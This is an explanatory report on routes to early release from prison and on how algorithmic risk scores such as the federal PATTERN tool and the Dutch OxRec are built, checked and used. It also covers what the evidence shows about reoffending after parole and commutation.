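# Mercy and second chances in algorithm-assisted release decisions

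## How can a person leave prison early, and who decides?

Early release means that a person leaves prison before the end of their sentence. Most prison systems allow it in some form. The person usually serves the rest of the sentence in the community under conditions, and can go back to prison for breaking them. Parole boards, judges, governors, presidents, prison departments and legislatures each hold part of the power to grant it. Many of them, especially parole boards, now consult a risk score, a number or category computed from a person's record that estimates the chance of reoffending. Officials have traditionally also asked other questions, such as whether the prisoner has changed or whether the punishment has gone on long enough. As risk scores have spread, people have begun to argue about what happens to those questions.

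### The routes out

In discretionary parole, a board decides case by case whether to release someone under supervision before the sentence ends. Wang (2025) found in *Parole in Perspective*, a survey for a group that campaigns for wider parole, that 35 American states have it for many or most prison sentences, including Louisiana, which ended nearly all of it in 2024. Governors appoint most board members, and fear of a public backlash can shape their decisions, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Parole 101*. In 24 of the 35 states, the test is some version of a "reasonable probability" that the applicant will obey the law. All 35 boards must also weigh the seriousness of the crime, the criminal history or both, which the judge already considered at sentencing. Only about half of the statutes mention conduct or achievements in prison.

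Under automatic release, a legislature instead of a board sets the fraction of a sentence that people in a given category must serve, and they leave once they have served it. A recent example is the Sentencing Act 2026 in England and Wales, which has a start date of 1 October 2026. Most adults who would have left after 40 or 50 percent of a standard sentence leave after a third, and a group that used to serve two thirds leaves after half. On a six-year sentence, the first group spends two years in prison, two under probation supervision and two under conditions without routine supervision. The scheme excludes life sentences and cases in which a court has found the person dangerous. In August 2026 the government also excluded rape, serious child sexual offences, manslaughter and causing death by dangerous driving.

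Ministers first described the early release scheme as "earned progression". The Institute for Government's *How will the new prison early release scheme work?* rejects the label, because prisoners don't have to show good behaviour or rehabilitation to be released. An independent adjudicator can, however, delay their release by adding days for serious breaches of prison rules. The scheme was meant to free up space, as adult men's prisons were running at about 97 percent of capacity.

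Clemency is the power of a head of state or governor to pardon a person or reduce a sentence. A pardon forgives the offence, and most people who receive one have already left prison. Commutation shortens the sentence but leaves the conviction in place, and often it only brings forward the date when a parole board may consider the case. *Executive inaction* (Awan and Quandt, 2022) describes how federal applications pass from the Office of the Pardon Attorney in the Justice Department to the deputy attorney general, then to the White House counsel, then to the president. The president may bypass this process and act alone. Some governors can also act alone, while others need a board's recommendation. No statute sets a test that a president must apply.

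Compassionate release is for people whose circumstances have changed drastically, typically because of terminal illness, old age or a family emergency. In the federal system, a judge decides whether there are "extraordinary and compelling reasons" for release, and since 2018 prisoners have been able to apply to the court themselves. In the states, the parole board or the prison department usually decides. John Dougherty, a former Philadelphia labour leader serving six years, sought early release in two ways. In spring 2026 he testified to a federal judge about his wife's health, and he had also asked the White House for a commutation. President Trump refused that request in July, along with about 5,600 others, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *President Donald Trump denied Johnny Doc's request* (2026).

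People in home confinement serve the same sentence at home instead of in prison. The federal Bureau of Prisons chooses who goes, ordinarily for the last months of a term, and it moved thousands of people home during the COVID-19 pandemic. Prisoners can also earn credits. Many states take days off a sentence for good conduct, and the federal First Step Act of 2018 added credits of 10 or 15 days for every 30 days of taking part in programmes. Federal prisoners can use these programme credits to move earlier to home confinement or a halfway house, and to begin supervised release up to a year early. With narrow exceptions, they can use the credits only if the Bureau's risk tool, PATTERN, places them in the minimum or low category.

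### What a prisoner can claim as a right

American law treats parole and clemency largely as favours. In the leading parole case, *Greenholtz v. Nebraska Penal Inmates* (1979), prisoners whom Nebraska's board had turned down argued that the constitutional guarantee of due process entitled them to fuller hearings and reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court held that nobody has a constitutional right to conditional release before a valid sentence expires, because the conviction has already extinguished the right to liberty. Revoking parole differs because the person loses a freedom they already have, and the first issue is the factual one of whether they broke the conditions. Granting parole depends in large part on subjective judgement of what the Court, quoting a law professor, called "what a man is and what he may become".

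The Court did agree with the prisoners that Nebraska's statute created an expectation of release that deserved some protection, because it provided that the board "shall" release an eligible prisoner unless it found one of four reasons to wait. But a prisoner was due only a chance to be heard and, after a refusal, an explanation of where he fell short. The board did not have to identify its evidence. In *Board of Pardons v. Allen* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court found a similar expectation in a Montana statute that also used "shall". In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), it told federal courts to check only whether the prisoner had received the hearing and the reasons.

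Applicants for clemency have even less legal protection. Connecticut gives the power to commute sentences to a Board of Pardons, and in the 1970s at least three quarters of people serving life received some favourable action from the board before completing their minimum terms. David Dumschat, serving life for murder, applied several times, and the board rejected him each time without explanation. He sued to make the board give its reasons. On the day the trial court ruled for him, the board commuted his sentence and freed him, and other prisoners carried on the case. In *Connecticut Board of Pardons v. Dumschat* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that however often a board has shown leniency, an applicant has "simply a unilateral hope" and no right beyond the right to ask. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that liberty comes from something more fundamental than state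 statutes.

Prisoners have a stronger legal claim to good-time credits. In *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974), the Court held that officials could not arbitrarily take these credits away, because Nebraska's law made them conditional only on good behaviour. The strength of a prisoner's claim therefore depends heavily on how a legislature words its rules. A rule that ties release to a score can create a claim where a board's discretion would not, but it can also exclude people.

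### How often the answer is yes

Grant rates for parole vary enormously between states. The Prison Policy Initiative, the group for which Wang wrote, compiled hearings and grants from public reports and records requests. A selection:

| State | Hearings, 2024 | Grants, 2024 | Grant rate, 2019 | Grant rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 778 | 591 | 79% | 76% |
| Massachusetts | 2,909 | 1,913 | 64% | 66% |
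| Pennsylvania | 12,919 | 6,404 | 60% | 50% |
| Texas | 66,204 | 25,875 | 36% | 39% |
| Georgia | 19,328 | 5,443 | 38% | 28% |
| Alabama | 2,786 | 565 | 31% | 20% |
| California | 6,043 | 1,150 | 21% | 19% |
| South Carolina | 3,281 | 140 | 23% | 4% |

These rates are a rough guide because states differ in who comes before the board and what they record as a hearing, and because the compilers counted postponed decisions as refusals. Changes over time are more reliable, since each state's definitions mostly stay the same. Wang found lower rates than in 2019 in 21 states and higher rates in seven. Boards in 25 states also held over 68,000 fewer hearings in total in 2024 than in 2019. More recent figures from Alabama fit this trend. The Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama parole grant rate remains low in November report* (2025) reports that the state's board paroled 35 of the 224 people it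 considered in November 2025, or 16 percent.

Commutation is far rarer. Awan and Quandt, who also wrote for the Prison Policy Initiative, asked eight northeastern states for their records and counted 210 commutations from 2005 to mid-2021, about one a year for every 10,000 prisoners. Connecticut granted five of 224 applications between 2016 and mid-2021. That is clearly far below its rate in Dumschat's day, although the older figure covers only people serving life, so the two are not strictly comparable. Massachusetts commuted 218 sentences from the 1950s through the 1970s, mostly for people serving life for murder, and 29 in the next four decades.

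The number of federal commutations varies widely by president. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Clemency Statistics*, George W. Bush received 8,576 requests for commutation and granted 11. Trump in his first term received 10,109 and granted 94, and Barack Obama received 33,149 and granted 1,715. Joe Biden granted 4,165, of which 4,033 came in his last three and a half months, when he commuted the sentences of whole categories of people, chiefly those already on home confinement and those serving long terms for drug offences. An ordinary applicant's chances were much lower than that total suggests. According to the department's *Past Clemency Action and Statistics (2009-2025)*, only 6 percent of the pardon and commutation applications filed during Biden's term were granted.

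The Justice Department's application process has mattered even less in Trump's second term. By mid-December 2025 only 17 people had received clemency through it, according to *Trump's Clemency Gap* (2025), from Rep. Ayanna Pressley's office. Pressley, a Democrat, has sponsored a bill to take clemency review away from the department, so her office is hardly neutral. But Figueroa Hernandez (2026), in *Ex-Long Island lawyer in mortgage fraud case loses bid for Trump pardon*, also describes White House aides taking a more active part, and reports that lobbyists disclosed $2.1 million in fees in 2025 from clients seeking pardons. The White House told her that its review is rigorous and involves both its own lawyers and the department. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed another 63 pardons and commutations. Until then his second-term clemency had gone mainly to friends, allies, well-known figures and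 others he considers unfairly prosecuted, according to the Associated Press' *President Trump signs more pardons and commutations* (2026).

### Three grounds for letting someone out

An official who favours early release may believe that the person is unlikely to reoffend, that the person has changed, or that the person deserves mercy. People often run these together, and in many cases they do coincide. They are still separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The chance of reoffending is a prediction, which later events can test across a large group. Change is a judgement about someone's character and conduct now, compared with the time of the crime. Mercy means punishing someone less than the rules allow, out of concern for that person, and it can be right even for somebody who is neither safe nor reformed. (Philosophers disagree about when, if ever, it is right.)

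Victor, a hypothetical prisoner, is 67 and in the twenty-ninth year of a life sentence for killing his business partner. His risk score is low, mostly because few men his age commit new crimes. He has not changed. He refuses every course and still says that his partner deserved to die. He also has a wasting disease and perhaps a year to live. The board should release him if it considers only risk, and keep him if it considers only whether he has changed. Mercy would be a reason to send him to a hospice in either case. Another hypothetical prisoner is 31 and healthy, with a first arrest at 13 and a long record. He has given up drugs, trained as an electrician and written to his victims. His risk score is high and the evidence that he has changed is good, but nothing about his situation calls for special compassion.

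Statutes seldom separate the grounds for release. The Nebraska statute in *Greenholtz* listed four reasons to delay it: a substantial risk that the prisoner would break parole conditions, the chance that release would promote disrespect for the law or make the crime seem less serious, harm to prison discipline, and the benefit of further treatment or training. The first concerns risk, and the last relates to change in the prisoner. None mentions mercy, although a board that overlooks the seriousness of a crime might be showing it.

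Parole boards can also refuse to release someone who is low risk and has clearly changed. *Mercy towards decarceration* (Cox and Betts, 2021) describes Michael, who committed a murder at 16 in New York. He had a low risk score, had taken college courses and had kept a clean disciplinary record, but the board turned him down seven times because of the crime itself and pressure from the victim's family. He was released after 38 years. Betts worked on his case, so this is an advocate's account.

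Cox and Betts also distinguish mercy from leniency that rewards merit, and they argue that most of what passes for mercy in American justice is the latter. Another of their cases, Charles, wants clemency for a killing that sent him to prison at 19. Officials classed him as a gang leader and held him in a unit where he could not join college or leadership programmes. Law firms that prepare clemency petitions for free passed him over because he could not show "exemplary" rehabilitation, so he had to show merit even to get their help in seeking mercy.

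Some early release rests on none of these grounds. When a government releases people because its prisons are full, it is lenient in the sense that its decision is milder than the earlier rule, but the decision is not based on anything about the people released.

### How prediction entered parole

Of the three grounds, only the chance of reoffending has long been measured. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a study of 3,000 men on parole from three Illinois institutions. He took 21 facts about each man, among them his offence, work record, father's nationality and "social type" (such as "hobo"), and identified the categories of men who had violated parole less often than average. A man scored one point for each favourable category. Among men with 16 or more points, 1.5 percent had violated parole, compared with 76 percent of those with two to four.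 Burgess calculated these rates on the same men he had used to derive the points, which makes any such table look more accurate than it will be on new cases. Illinois began using the method in its prisons in the 1930s, but few other states followed for a generation.

In the 1970s, after critics attacked its decisions as arbitrary and unexplained, the federal parole board worked with the researchers Don Gottfredson, Leslie Wilkins and Peter Hoffman to develop the Salient Factor Score, which established the lasting form of prediction in parole decisions. The score added up points for a handful of items, such as previous convictions, previous imprisonment and age at first commitment, and a higher total meant a better chance of success on parole. The board combined the score with the severity of the offence in a grid, and each cell gave a range of months to serve. Hearing examiners could go outside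 the range if they gave reasons, which was how they could act on a belief that someone had changed or a wish to be merciful. Later the board allowed a modest reduction for outstanding work in programmes.

Congress abolished federal parole for crimes committed from November 1987 onwards, but by then the use of risk scores in parole decisions had spread to the states. Texas still combines a risk score with an offence rating to produce a guideline level from 1 to 7. Newer tools, such as the Canadian-designed Level of Service Inventory, consider facts that can change during a sentence as well as the fixed facts of a criminal record. Most of the 35 boards in Wang's survey consult a score at some stage, often as one item among many. Hawaii's law goes further by requiring its board to parole an applicant whom the assessment rates low-risk, unless the applicant meets certain criteria or the board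 can show good cause to refuse.

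## How is a release risk score calculated, and can a prisoner lower it?

The risk score that most parole boards consult is a sum of points. Researchers study the records of people who left prison some years ago to find which facts were associated with reoffending. Staff then look up the same facts about a current prisoner and add up the points for each. How far he can lower the total depends on how much of it comes from his past. PATTERN, the federal tool that largely determines who can use First Step Act credits, is the best one to examine because the Justice Department publishes every item and its points.

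### Building a score

The designers first choose what to predict and over what period. PATTERN predicts two outcomes over the three years after release. General recidivism means any new arrest (including for drink-driving, but not for other traffic offences) or any return to federal custody. Violent recidivism means a new arrest for a violent offence. A person can therefore count as a general recidivist even if prosecutors drop the case, or if he goes back to prison for a technical violation (a breach of release conditions that is not a new crime).

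These choices also set the base rate, the share of the whole group that reoffends. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, checks PATTERN against new groups of released prisoners. Its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) reports that among men who left federal prison in the year to September 2019, 28.5 percent met the general definition within one year and 46.8 percent within three. The department hopes to try reconviction as the outcome instead of rearrest. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Federal Prisons* (2026) that it was too soon to tell whether the department could get the data.

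The next step is to fit a statistical model to past releases. The most common method is logistic regression, which has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of reoffending, each x is a fact about the person, such as an age band or a number of past convictions, and each b is its weight. A computer calculates the weights that make the predicted chances best fit the actual outcomes. It estimates them together, so the weight for age reflects the difference between younger and older people whose records are otherwise alike.

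The weights are awkward decimals, so designers usually rescale and round them to whole points. PATTERN's points rise in even steps. Each younger age band adds seven points to a man's general score, and each higher band of criminal history adds eight. Even steps make the arithmetic easy, but they give turning 30 the same weight as turning 61. *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) documents how researchers estimated new models and reassigned the points to produce the current version, 1.3.

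Finally, officials divide the range of total scores into levels. The First Step Act requires four (minimum, low, medium and high), and officials choose where each begins. In April 2022 the attorney general moved the cut points on the general scales, which reduced the gap between racial groups in who was placed in the higher levels. Moving a cut point changes who gets the benefits of a low rating, but not anyone's estimated chance of reoffending.

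### What goes into PATTERN

PATTERN has a general and a violent scale, each with a version for men and a version for women. A person's overall level is the higher of his two results. The men's versions work like this:

| Item | General scale | Violent scale |
|---|---|---|
| Age at assessment | 0 (over 60) to 35 (under 26) | 0 to 20 |
| Criminal history points | 0 to 40 | 0 to 15 |
| Current violent offence | 5 | 7 |
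| Sex offence conviction | 2 | not used |
| Past escapes | 0 to 9 | 0 to 6 |
| Past violence | 0 to 7 | 0 to 14 |
| Misconduct in prison (three items) | 0 to 9 | 0 to 9 |
| Refusing to pay restitution or family support | 2 | not used |
| Education | 0 to −2 | 0 to −2 |
| Drug programme status | 0 to −6 | 0 to −3 |
| Programmes completed | 0 to −12 | 0 to −4 |
| Work programmes completed | 0 to −2 | 0 to −2 |
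| **Minimum** | −22 to 5 | −11 to 7 |
| **Low** | 6 to 39 | 8 to 24 |
| **Medium** | 40 to 54 | 25 to 31 |
| **High** | 55 to 109 | 32 to 71 |

Federal sentencing rules assign criminal history points for a person's earlier sentences. That total and the person's age can together account for 75 of the 109 points on the general scale.

GAO classes four of PATTERN's fifteen items as static, meaning that the prisoner cannot change them, and the other eleven as dynamic. Prisoners have less control over their scores than this classification suggests. Points for past violence and past escapes fall only with time. Good conduct does not lower the score, but misconduct can add up to nine points. Prisoners can lower their scores through education, drug treatment, programmes and work, but for a man with a history of drug abuse these can remove at most 20 points from the general score and 10 from the violent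 one. A man with no drug problem gets six points off the general score for that alone, two more than someone who has completed residential treatment. One day's work in the federal prison industries counts as a completed work programme.

No man under 30 can be rated minimum risk, whatever his record and whatever he does in prison. On the men's general scale, a man aged 26 to 29 starts with 28 points and can lose at most 22, so he cannot score below 6, which is too high for the minimum category.

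The women's general scale gives more credit for education (up to six points) and drug programme status (up to nine), and slightly less for other programmes.

### Two men, six years

Daniel, a hypothetical prisoner, arrives at 28 to serve nine years for selling drugs. He has eight criminal history points and committed a minor assault three years earlier. He has no school diploma, and staff record a drug problem. Over the next six years he earns a high school equivalency certificate, completes residential drug treatment, and takes four adult education courses, a drug education course and a parenting course. He also finishes a vocational course and works in the prison industries. Staff never write him up for misconduct.

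| Item | General, at 28 | General, at 34 | Violent, at 28 | Violent, at 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 28 | 21 | 16 | 12 |
| Criminal history | 24 | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Past violence | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Education | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Drug treatment | 0 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Programmes | 0 | −9 | 0 | −3 |
| Work programmes | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Total** | **57** | **31** | **35** | **18** |
| **Level** | **High** | **Low** | **High** | **Low** |

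Daniel moves from high to low on both scales, which matters most for his credits. Of the 26 points he loses on the general scale, 17 come from education, treatment, courses and work, seven from turning 30, and two from the time since the assault. The remaining points come mostly from his age and criminal history. If he were still in prison after 60 with the same courses completed, he would score 8, three points too high for the minimum level.

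Owen, also hypothetical, arrives at the same age as Daniel and does exactly what Daniel does. But he has 14 criminal history points, a serious assault three years before arrival, and a current conviction for illegally possessing a gun, which PATTERN classes as a violent offence. He starts at 80 on the general scale and 52 on the violent one. Six years later his scores are 55 and 37, both still high. Five more courses would lower him to medium on the general scale, but he would stay high on the violent scale and so high overall. If he remained in prison, kept out of trouble and took no more courses, he would first reach low on both scales at age 51.

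Both men earned the same 17-point deduction. Whether it makes a difference depends on each man's starting score, which was set before he entered prison.

### How well the score predicts

The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen man who was rearrested or returned to custody within three years had a higher score than a randomly chosen man who was not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. For men who left prison in the year to September 2019, the general score had an AUC of 0.775 at their last assessment and 0.739 at their first. On the other three scales, the AUC at the last assessment was between 0.745 and 0.776. Most of this evidence comes from Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, two academics whom the department pays to review the tool. They also published a validation in a journal, *Revalidation of the First Step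 Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025).

Reoffending rises with each level. These are the percentages with a new arrest or return to custody (general) or a new arrest for violence (violent) within three years:

| Level at last assessment | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| Low | 31.4 | 10.3 | 33.7 | 7.3 |
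| Medium | 58.9 | 21.1 | 55.8 | 17.1 |
| High | 77.5 | 38.7 | 69.7 | 21.4 |

The levels clearly separate groups but are much less informative about any one person. More than 60 percent of the men at the high level for violence had no new violent arrest in three years. On PATTERN's general scale, 5,393 men rated medium or high were false positives, with no new arrest or return, while 4,963 men rated minimum or low did have one.

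The second kind of error worries people whose first concern is public safety. They object that some of the people any such tool rates as low-risk will be released earlier and go on to hurt someone. *The First Step Act's Risk and Needs Assessment Program* (Stimson, 2020), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls the creation of the assessment system a major achievement of the Act, but its subtitle describes the system as "a work in progress". Of the 19,118 men with a minimum or low violent score in the National Institute of Justice's data, 1,486 had a new arrest for violence within three years.

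That is about 8 percent, compared with 19 percent of all the men released, so the tool does pick out a safer group. PATTERN played no part in these men's release, because the Bureau of Prisons did not start using it until 2020. For people with a release date, a low score mainly affects when they leave. The Act also bars people convicted of many violent and sexual offences from earning credits. The objection still has some force, because prison would have prevented or delayed any crime committed during an extra year outside. The 2019 figures cannot show how much of this crime there has been, because that depends on the people actually released under the Act.

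The Act also requires the department to check whether PATTERN is racially neutral. People with the same score reoffend at different rates depending on their race or ethnicity, so the tool is not calibrated across groups. Among men with equal general scores, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to have a new arrest or return to custody within three years, Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. On the violent scale, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new violent arrest. The Institute calls these disparities its leading concern about PATTERN. It had not found a fix by the time of its 2024 review, and the gap for Black men on the general scale had widened since the previous review.

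### Does a lower score mean a safer person?

Of the men with at least two assessments, 30.5 percent had moved to a lower risk level on the general scale by their last one, 66.5 percent had stayed at the same level, and 3 percent had moved up. Their general scores fell by an average of 7.5 points, and age accounted for about a third of that drop. On the men's violent scale, the average drop was only 3 points, and age accounted for nearly half of it.

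Men whose general level fell were less likely to have a new arrest or return within three years (35.5 percent) than men who stayed at the same level (47.4 percent) or rose (64.8 percent). This comparison is crude, because the three groups did not start from the same scores. The reviewers therefore also fitted a model with both the first score and the later change in it. For men on the general scale over three years, the published figures amount to:

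odds of reoffending ≈ 0.13 × 1.05^(first score) × 1.06^(change in score)

For Daniel, who began at 57, the formula gives a roughly two in three chance of reoffending if his score never changes. With his fall of 26 points, the chance is roughly one in three. These are rough estimates because the published figures are rounded. Losing a point in prison therefore goes with at least as large a difference in reoffending as starting one point lower, which is good evidence that changes in the score help predict reoffending.

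This result doesn't show that the courses caused the difference, because people who sign up for six courses may be the ones who had already decided to stop offending. It also may not apply as well today. Everyone in this sample left prison before the Bureau began scoring people with PATTERN in January 2020, so nobody could take a course to lower their score. Now that a course can lower a score, and a lower score can bring release closer, people with no particular wish to change have a reason to enrol, and completing a course may be a weaker sign that someone wants to change. The first group that could test this left prison in the year to September 2020, although the pandemic will make its results hard to interpret. As of January 2026, the Institute's latest review, from August 2024, covered only the 2019 releases.

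### Waiting for an assessment

Just over half of federal prisoners with a risk rating were in the two lowest levels at the end of 2024. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026) reports that 11.7 percent of the 141,209 people with a rating were minimum risk, 43.3 percent low, 19 percent medium and 26 percent high. About 83 percent of women were minimum or low, compared with 53 percent of men. Ratings differed even more by age. Nobody aged 24 or younger was rated minimum, while 93 percent of people aged 65 or over were minimum or low.

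Sixty-nine percent of people serving life had low risk scores, compared with 46 percent of those serving less than a year. A low score is of little use to most people serving life, because credits bring a release date forward and a life sentence has no release date.

A score can fall only when someone recalculates it. GAO followed 57,902 people who entered federal prisons between June 2022 and March 2024. About 75 percent had their first risk assessment within 28 days, as the Bureau's policy requires, and most of the late ones came within 60 days. Almost everyone got the yearly reassessment that the Act requires. But the Bureau's own rules require one every 180 days, or every 90 days in the last year of a sentence. Staff met those deadlines for only 70 to 79 percent of first reassessments and a smaller share of later ones. For people in their last year, late first reassessments of risk were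 most often two to three months late.

Reassessments were late for ordinary administrative reasons. Staff run them by pressing a button in a decades-old database, and sometimes the system recorded nothing. It did not flag when a prisoner moved from the 180-day schedule to the 90-day one, and staff worked out the next date by hand. The Bureau had planned to automate the process by September 2023 but postponed this after staff left. In December 2025 it said the work would wait until it had replaced the database, which it expected to do in September 2026. Prisoners at the minimum or low level earn credits at the higher, 15-day rate only after two assessments in a row without an increase in risk, so a late assessment can delay the higher rate.

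Getting into the courses that lower a score can take longer still. Only ten of the Bureau's 48 approved programmes and one of its 73 approved activities reduce the score on completion. Anger Management, which every federal prison offers, is not among the courses on PATTERN's list. Residential drug treatment was available at 64 of 121 prisons in 2024. GAO found that 23 percent of the prisoners it studied completed no programme or activity at all from 2022 to 2024, and that ten of the 16 people whose files it read had waited more than two years for at least one course. Staff blamed a shortage of teachers and classrooms, and lockdowns. (Some courses are also meant for the end of a sentence, which explains part of the waiting.)

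Prisoners can still earn credits while they wait for a course. In practice, the Bureau awards credits to anyone eligible who has completed certain questionnaires and has not refused a recommended course or broken certain other conditions. A prisoner who spends two years on a waiting list can therefore build up credits the whole time but be unable to use them, because he never started the course that would have lowered his score.

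### What the score was meant for

Scores like these were designed to guide treatment as well as release decisions. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Canadian psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta and their colleagues developed an approach to rehabilitation called risk-need-responsivity. The risk principle is that the people most likely to reoffend should get the most intensive treatment, so a high score is a reason to offer someone more help. Low-risk people should mostly be left alone, since intensive programmes do little for them and can do harm by mixing them with more serious offenders. The need principle is that treatment should address the problems that drive someone's offending, such as addiction or criminal friends. The responsivity principle is that teaching should suit the way the person learns.

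The First Step Act keeps part of this idea. Besides PATTERN, staff use a separate assessment of 13 needs, which is supposed to steer people towards suitable courses. But the Act also makes leaving early depend on the risk score. Owen, who would get priority for treatment under the original theory, may still get treatment under the Act, but his high score also keeps him from using the credits he earns unless a warden approves a petition. The department's first validation of the needs assessment, in September 2024, found that some parts did not measure the needs they were supposed to, and that most prisoners were not in programmes for the needs staff had identified.

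The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which Andrews and Bonta designed, is closer to the theory. A trained interviewer scores 54 items covering criminal record and subjects such as work, family, friends, housing, drinking and attitudes, and many of the answers can change during a sentence. PATTERN has no interview. Software takes its items from prison records, and none of them concerns attitudes, family ties or job plans. That leaves less room for an interviewer's bias, but it also means that a change of heart doesn't affect the score unless it leads to a course certificate or a clean disciplinary record. COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts and prison systems in several states have used, combines records with a long questionnaire and ranks people from 1 to 10 against a comparison group. Its owner keeps the exact formula secret, so a prisoner can't work out a COMPAS score as we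 did above with Daniel's and Owen's scores.

### When the arithmetic is wrong

All of this assumes that the software adds up the points correctly. Reviewers rechecked the data and code for an early version of PATTERN and found scoring and coding errors, which led to the 2021 rebuild.

A more serious failure occurred in the Netherlands. Since 2018 the three Dutch probation organisations had used OxRec, a tool from Oxford University, in all their advice to courts, prosecutors and prisons. It takes 13 facts about a person and rates the chance of reoffending within two years as low, medium or high. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the program and reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky Use of Algorithms", 2026) that the formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison had been swapped, so prisoners' risk came out too low and other people's too high. The weight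 for drug problems was also wrong, at 0.512 instead of 0.571.

Other faults came from adapting the tool for use in the Netherlands. Its designers had derived the weights from data on people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch version counted volunteering and looking after one's children as work, but the Swedish data had counted only paid work. To leave out severe mental illness, the Dutch version treated everyone as having none. To leave out migration background, it gave everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for being a migrant, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. An earlier Dutch validation had produced an AUC of 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. The Inspectorate calls 0.68 "limited". On the same scale, PATTERN's results would be "reasonable".

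The inspectors measured the effect of the faults by running every possible combination of answers through the program with and without them. For general reoffending, the faults put about 21 percent of combinations in the wrong category, and two thirds of those were too low. For violent reoffending, they put about 6 percent in the wrong category. Because these are shares of possible combinations rather than of real people, the share of actual cases affected could be higher or lower.

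The errors went unnoticed for seven years because no single case could expose them: a person with a 40 percent chance of reoffending may or may not do so. Only someone who recalculated the scores from the published formula, or compared predictions with outcomes across many cases, would have noticed. The probation services corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, as the Dutch justice ministry told parliament in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). They intend to use it again once they have repaired it. The ministry regretted the errors but said that nobody could now establish whether they had changed any advice, because a probation officer's own judgement had gone into every recommendation.

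## How do people released early fare afterwards?

Records of arrests, convictions and returns to prison show what people did after release, but they are easy to misinterpret. In Louisiana, 22.2 percent of people released on parole reoffended within five years by the state's own measure, compared with 40.3 percent of people released at the end of their sentences, according to official figures that ProPublica reported. That gap could appear even if parole had no effect on reoffending.

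### Why raw comparisons mislead

Suppose that a prison holds 500 people with a 20 percent chance of reoffending and 500 with a 40 percent chance, and that parole doesn't change anyone's chance. A board that paroled only the first group would produce figures almost identical to Louisiana's. No board is that accurate, but Louisiana's turned down about half of the people who came before it in the years before 2024, and presumably it meant to turn down the more dangerous ones. People who get out early therefore differ from people who don't, a problem researchers call selection, and nobody can observe how the same person would have fared after the opposite decision.

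Reoffending rates also depend on the measure used. Arrest figures include some innocent people, while conviction figures leave out crimes that nobody could prove. Return-to-prison figures include technical violations, which are breaches of release conditions. People who have served their full sentence usually have no such conditions, so this measure can make parole look harmful. Pennsylvania's corrections department found that among people who left the state's prisons in 2008, 51 percent of those on parole were back in prison within three years, compared with 20 percent of those who had served their full terms.

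Recalls to prison and new charges can give very different pictures of how released people fare, as they do in England and Wales. The authorities there recalled 12,977 people in the first three months of 2026, more than they released, whereas the recall rate in 2012 was 20 percent. But only 22 percent of the recalls in early 2026 involved a new charge, according to *More people sent back to prison than released* (2026), a summary of official figures by the prison charity Pact. Recalls with a new charge rose modestly, from 2,384 in the first quarter of 2016 to 2,892 in the same quarter of 2026.

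The share of people who have reoffended also grows over time. In the federal data used to check PATTERN, the rate for men was much higher after three years than after one. A group followed for a few months will therefore look much safer than one followed for years.

### Commutation

Kate Brown, then governor of Oregon, commuted the sentences of 963 prisoners between July 2020 and October 2021 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Of these, 609 were medically vulnerable, and the other 354 had six months or less left to serve. People serving a sentence for a "person crime", such as assault, were not eligible. In *Recidivating Patterns of Individuals who Received a COVID Commutation*, Guinn, Officer and Sanchagrin (2025) compared the 963 with 8,149 people who were released normally from the state's prisons in 2020 and 2021. All three work for the Oregon Criminal Justice Commission, a state agency.

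| Within three years | All commuted (963) | Ordinary releases (8,149) | Released up to six months early (354) | Similar ordinary releases (4,115) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 44% | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| New conviction | 28% | 32% | 32% | 38% |
| Return to prison | 17% | 18% | 18% | 21% |

The commuted group and the ordinary releases had the same arrest rate, even though the commuted group had a higher average score on the state's risk tool (45.0 compared with 36.6). The last two columns give a fairer comparison because the analysts chose and weighted the ordinary releases to resemble the early-release group in age, sex, race and risk score. In that comparison, early release was associated with an estimated 6.2 percentage points fewer arrests and 7.6 points fewer convictions. The difference in returns to prison was small enough that it could be due to chance.

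These estimates may still make the commutations look better than they were. Officials considered each person's conduct over the previous year and whether he had somewhere to live, but the analysts had no data on either. People who had behaved well and had a home to go to might have done better anyway. The commuted group also had fewer arrests for person crimes (14 percent of everyone commuted, compared with 24 percent of ordinary releases), but that is to be expected because nobody serving time for such a crime could qualify. Most importantly, the matched group left only months early. The results are good evidence that releasing people slightly early did not lead to a large increase in arrests, but weak evidence about the effect of a governor taking ten years off a sentence.

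The evidence on people released from life sentences is much older. Renninger (1982), in *A Study of Recidivism Among Individuals Granted Executive Clemency in Pennsylvania 1968-1981*, looked up the police records of 2,043 people and could use those of 1,591.

| Type of clemency | People traced | Rearrested by January 1982 | Rearrested within three years | Rearrested within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
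| Minimum term shortened | 255 | 35.3% | 25.6% | 39.0% |
| Life sentence commuted | 260 | 23.5% | 13.6% | 17.0% |
| Maximum term shortened | 628 | 25.9% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Pardon | 448 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 5.4% |

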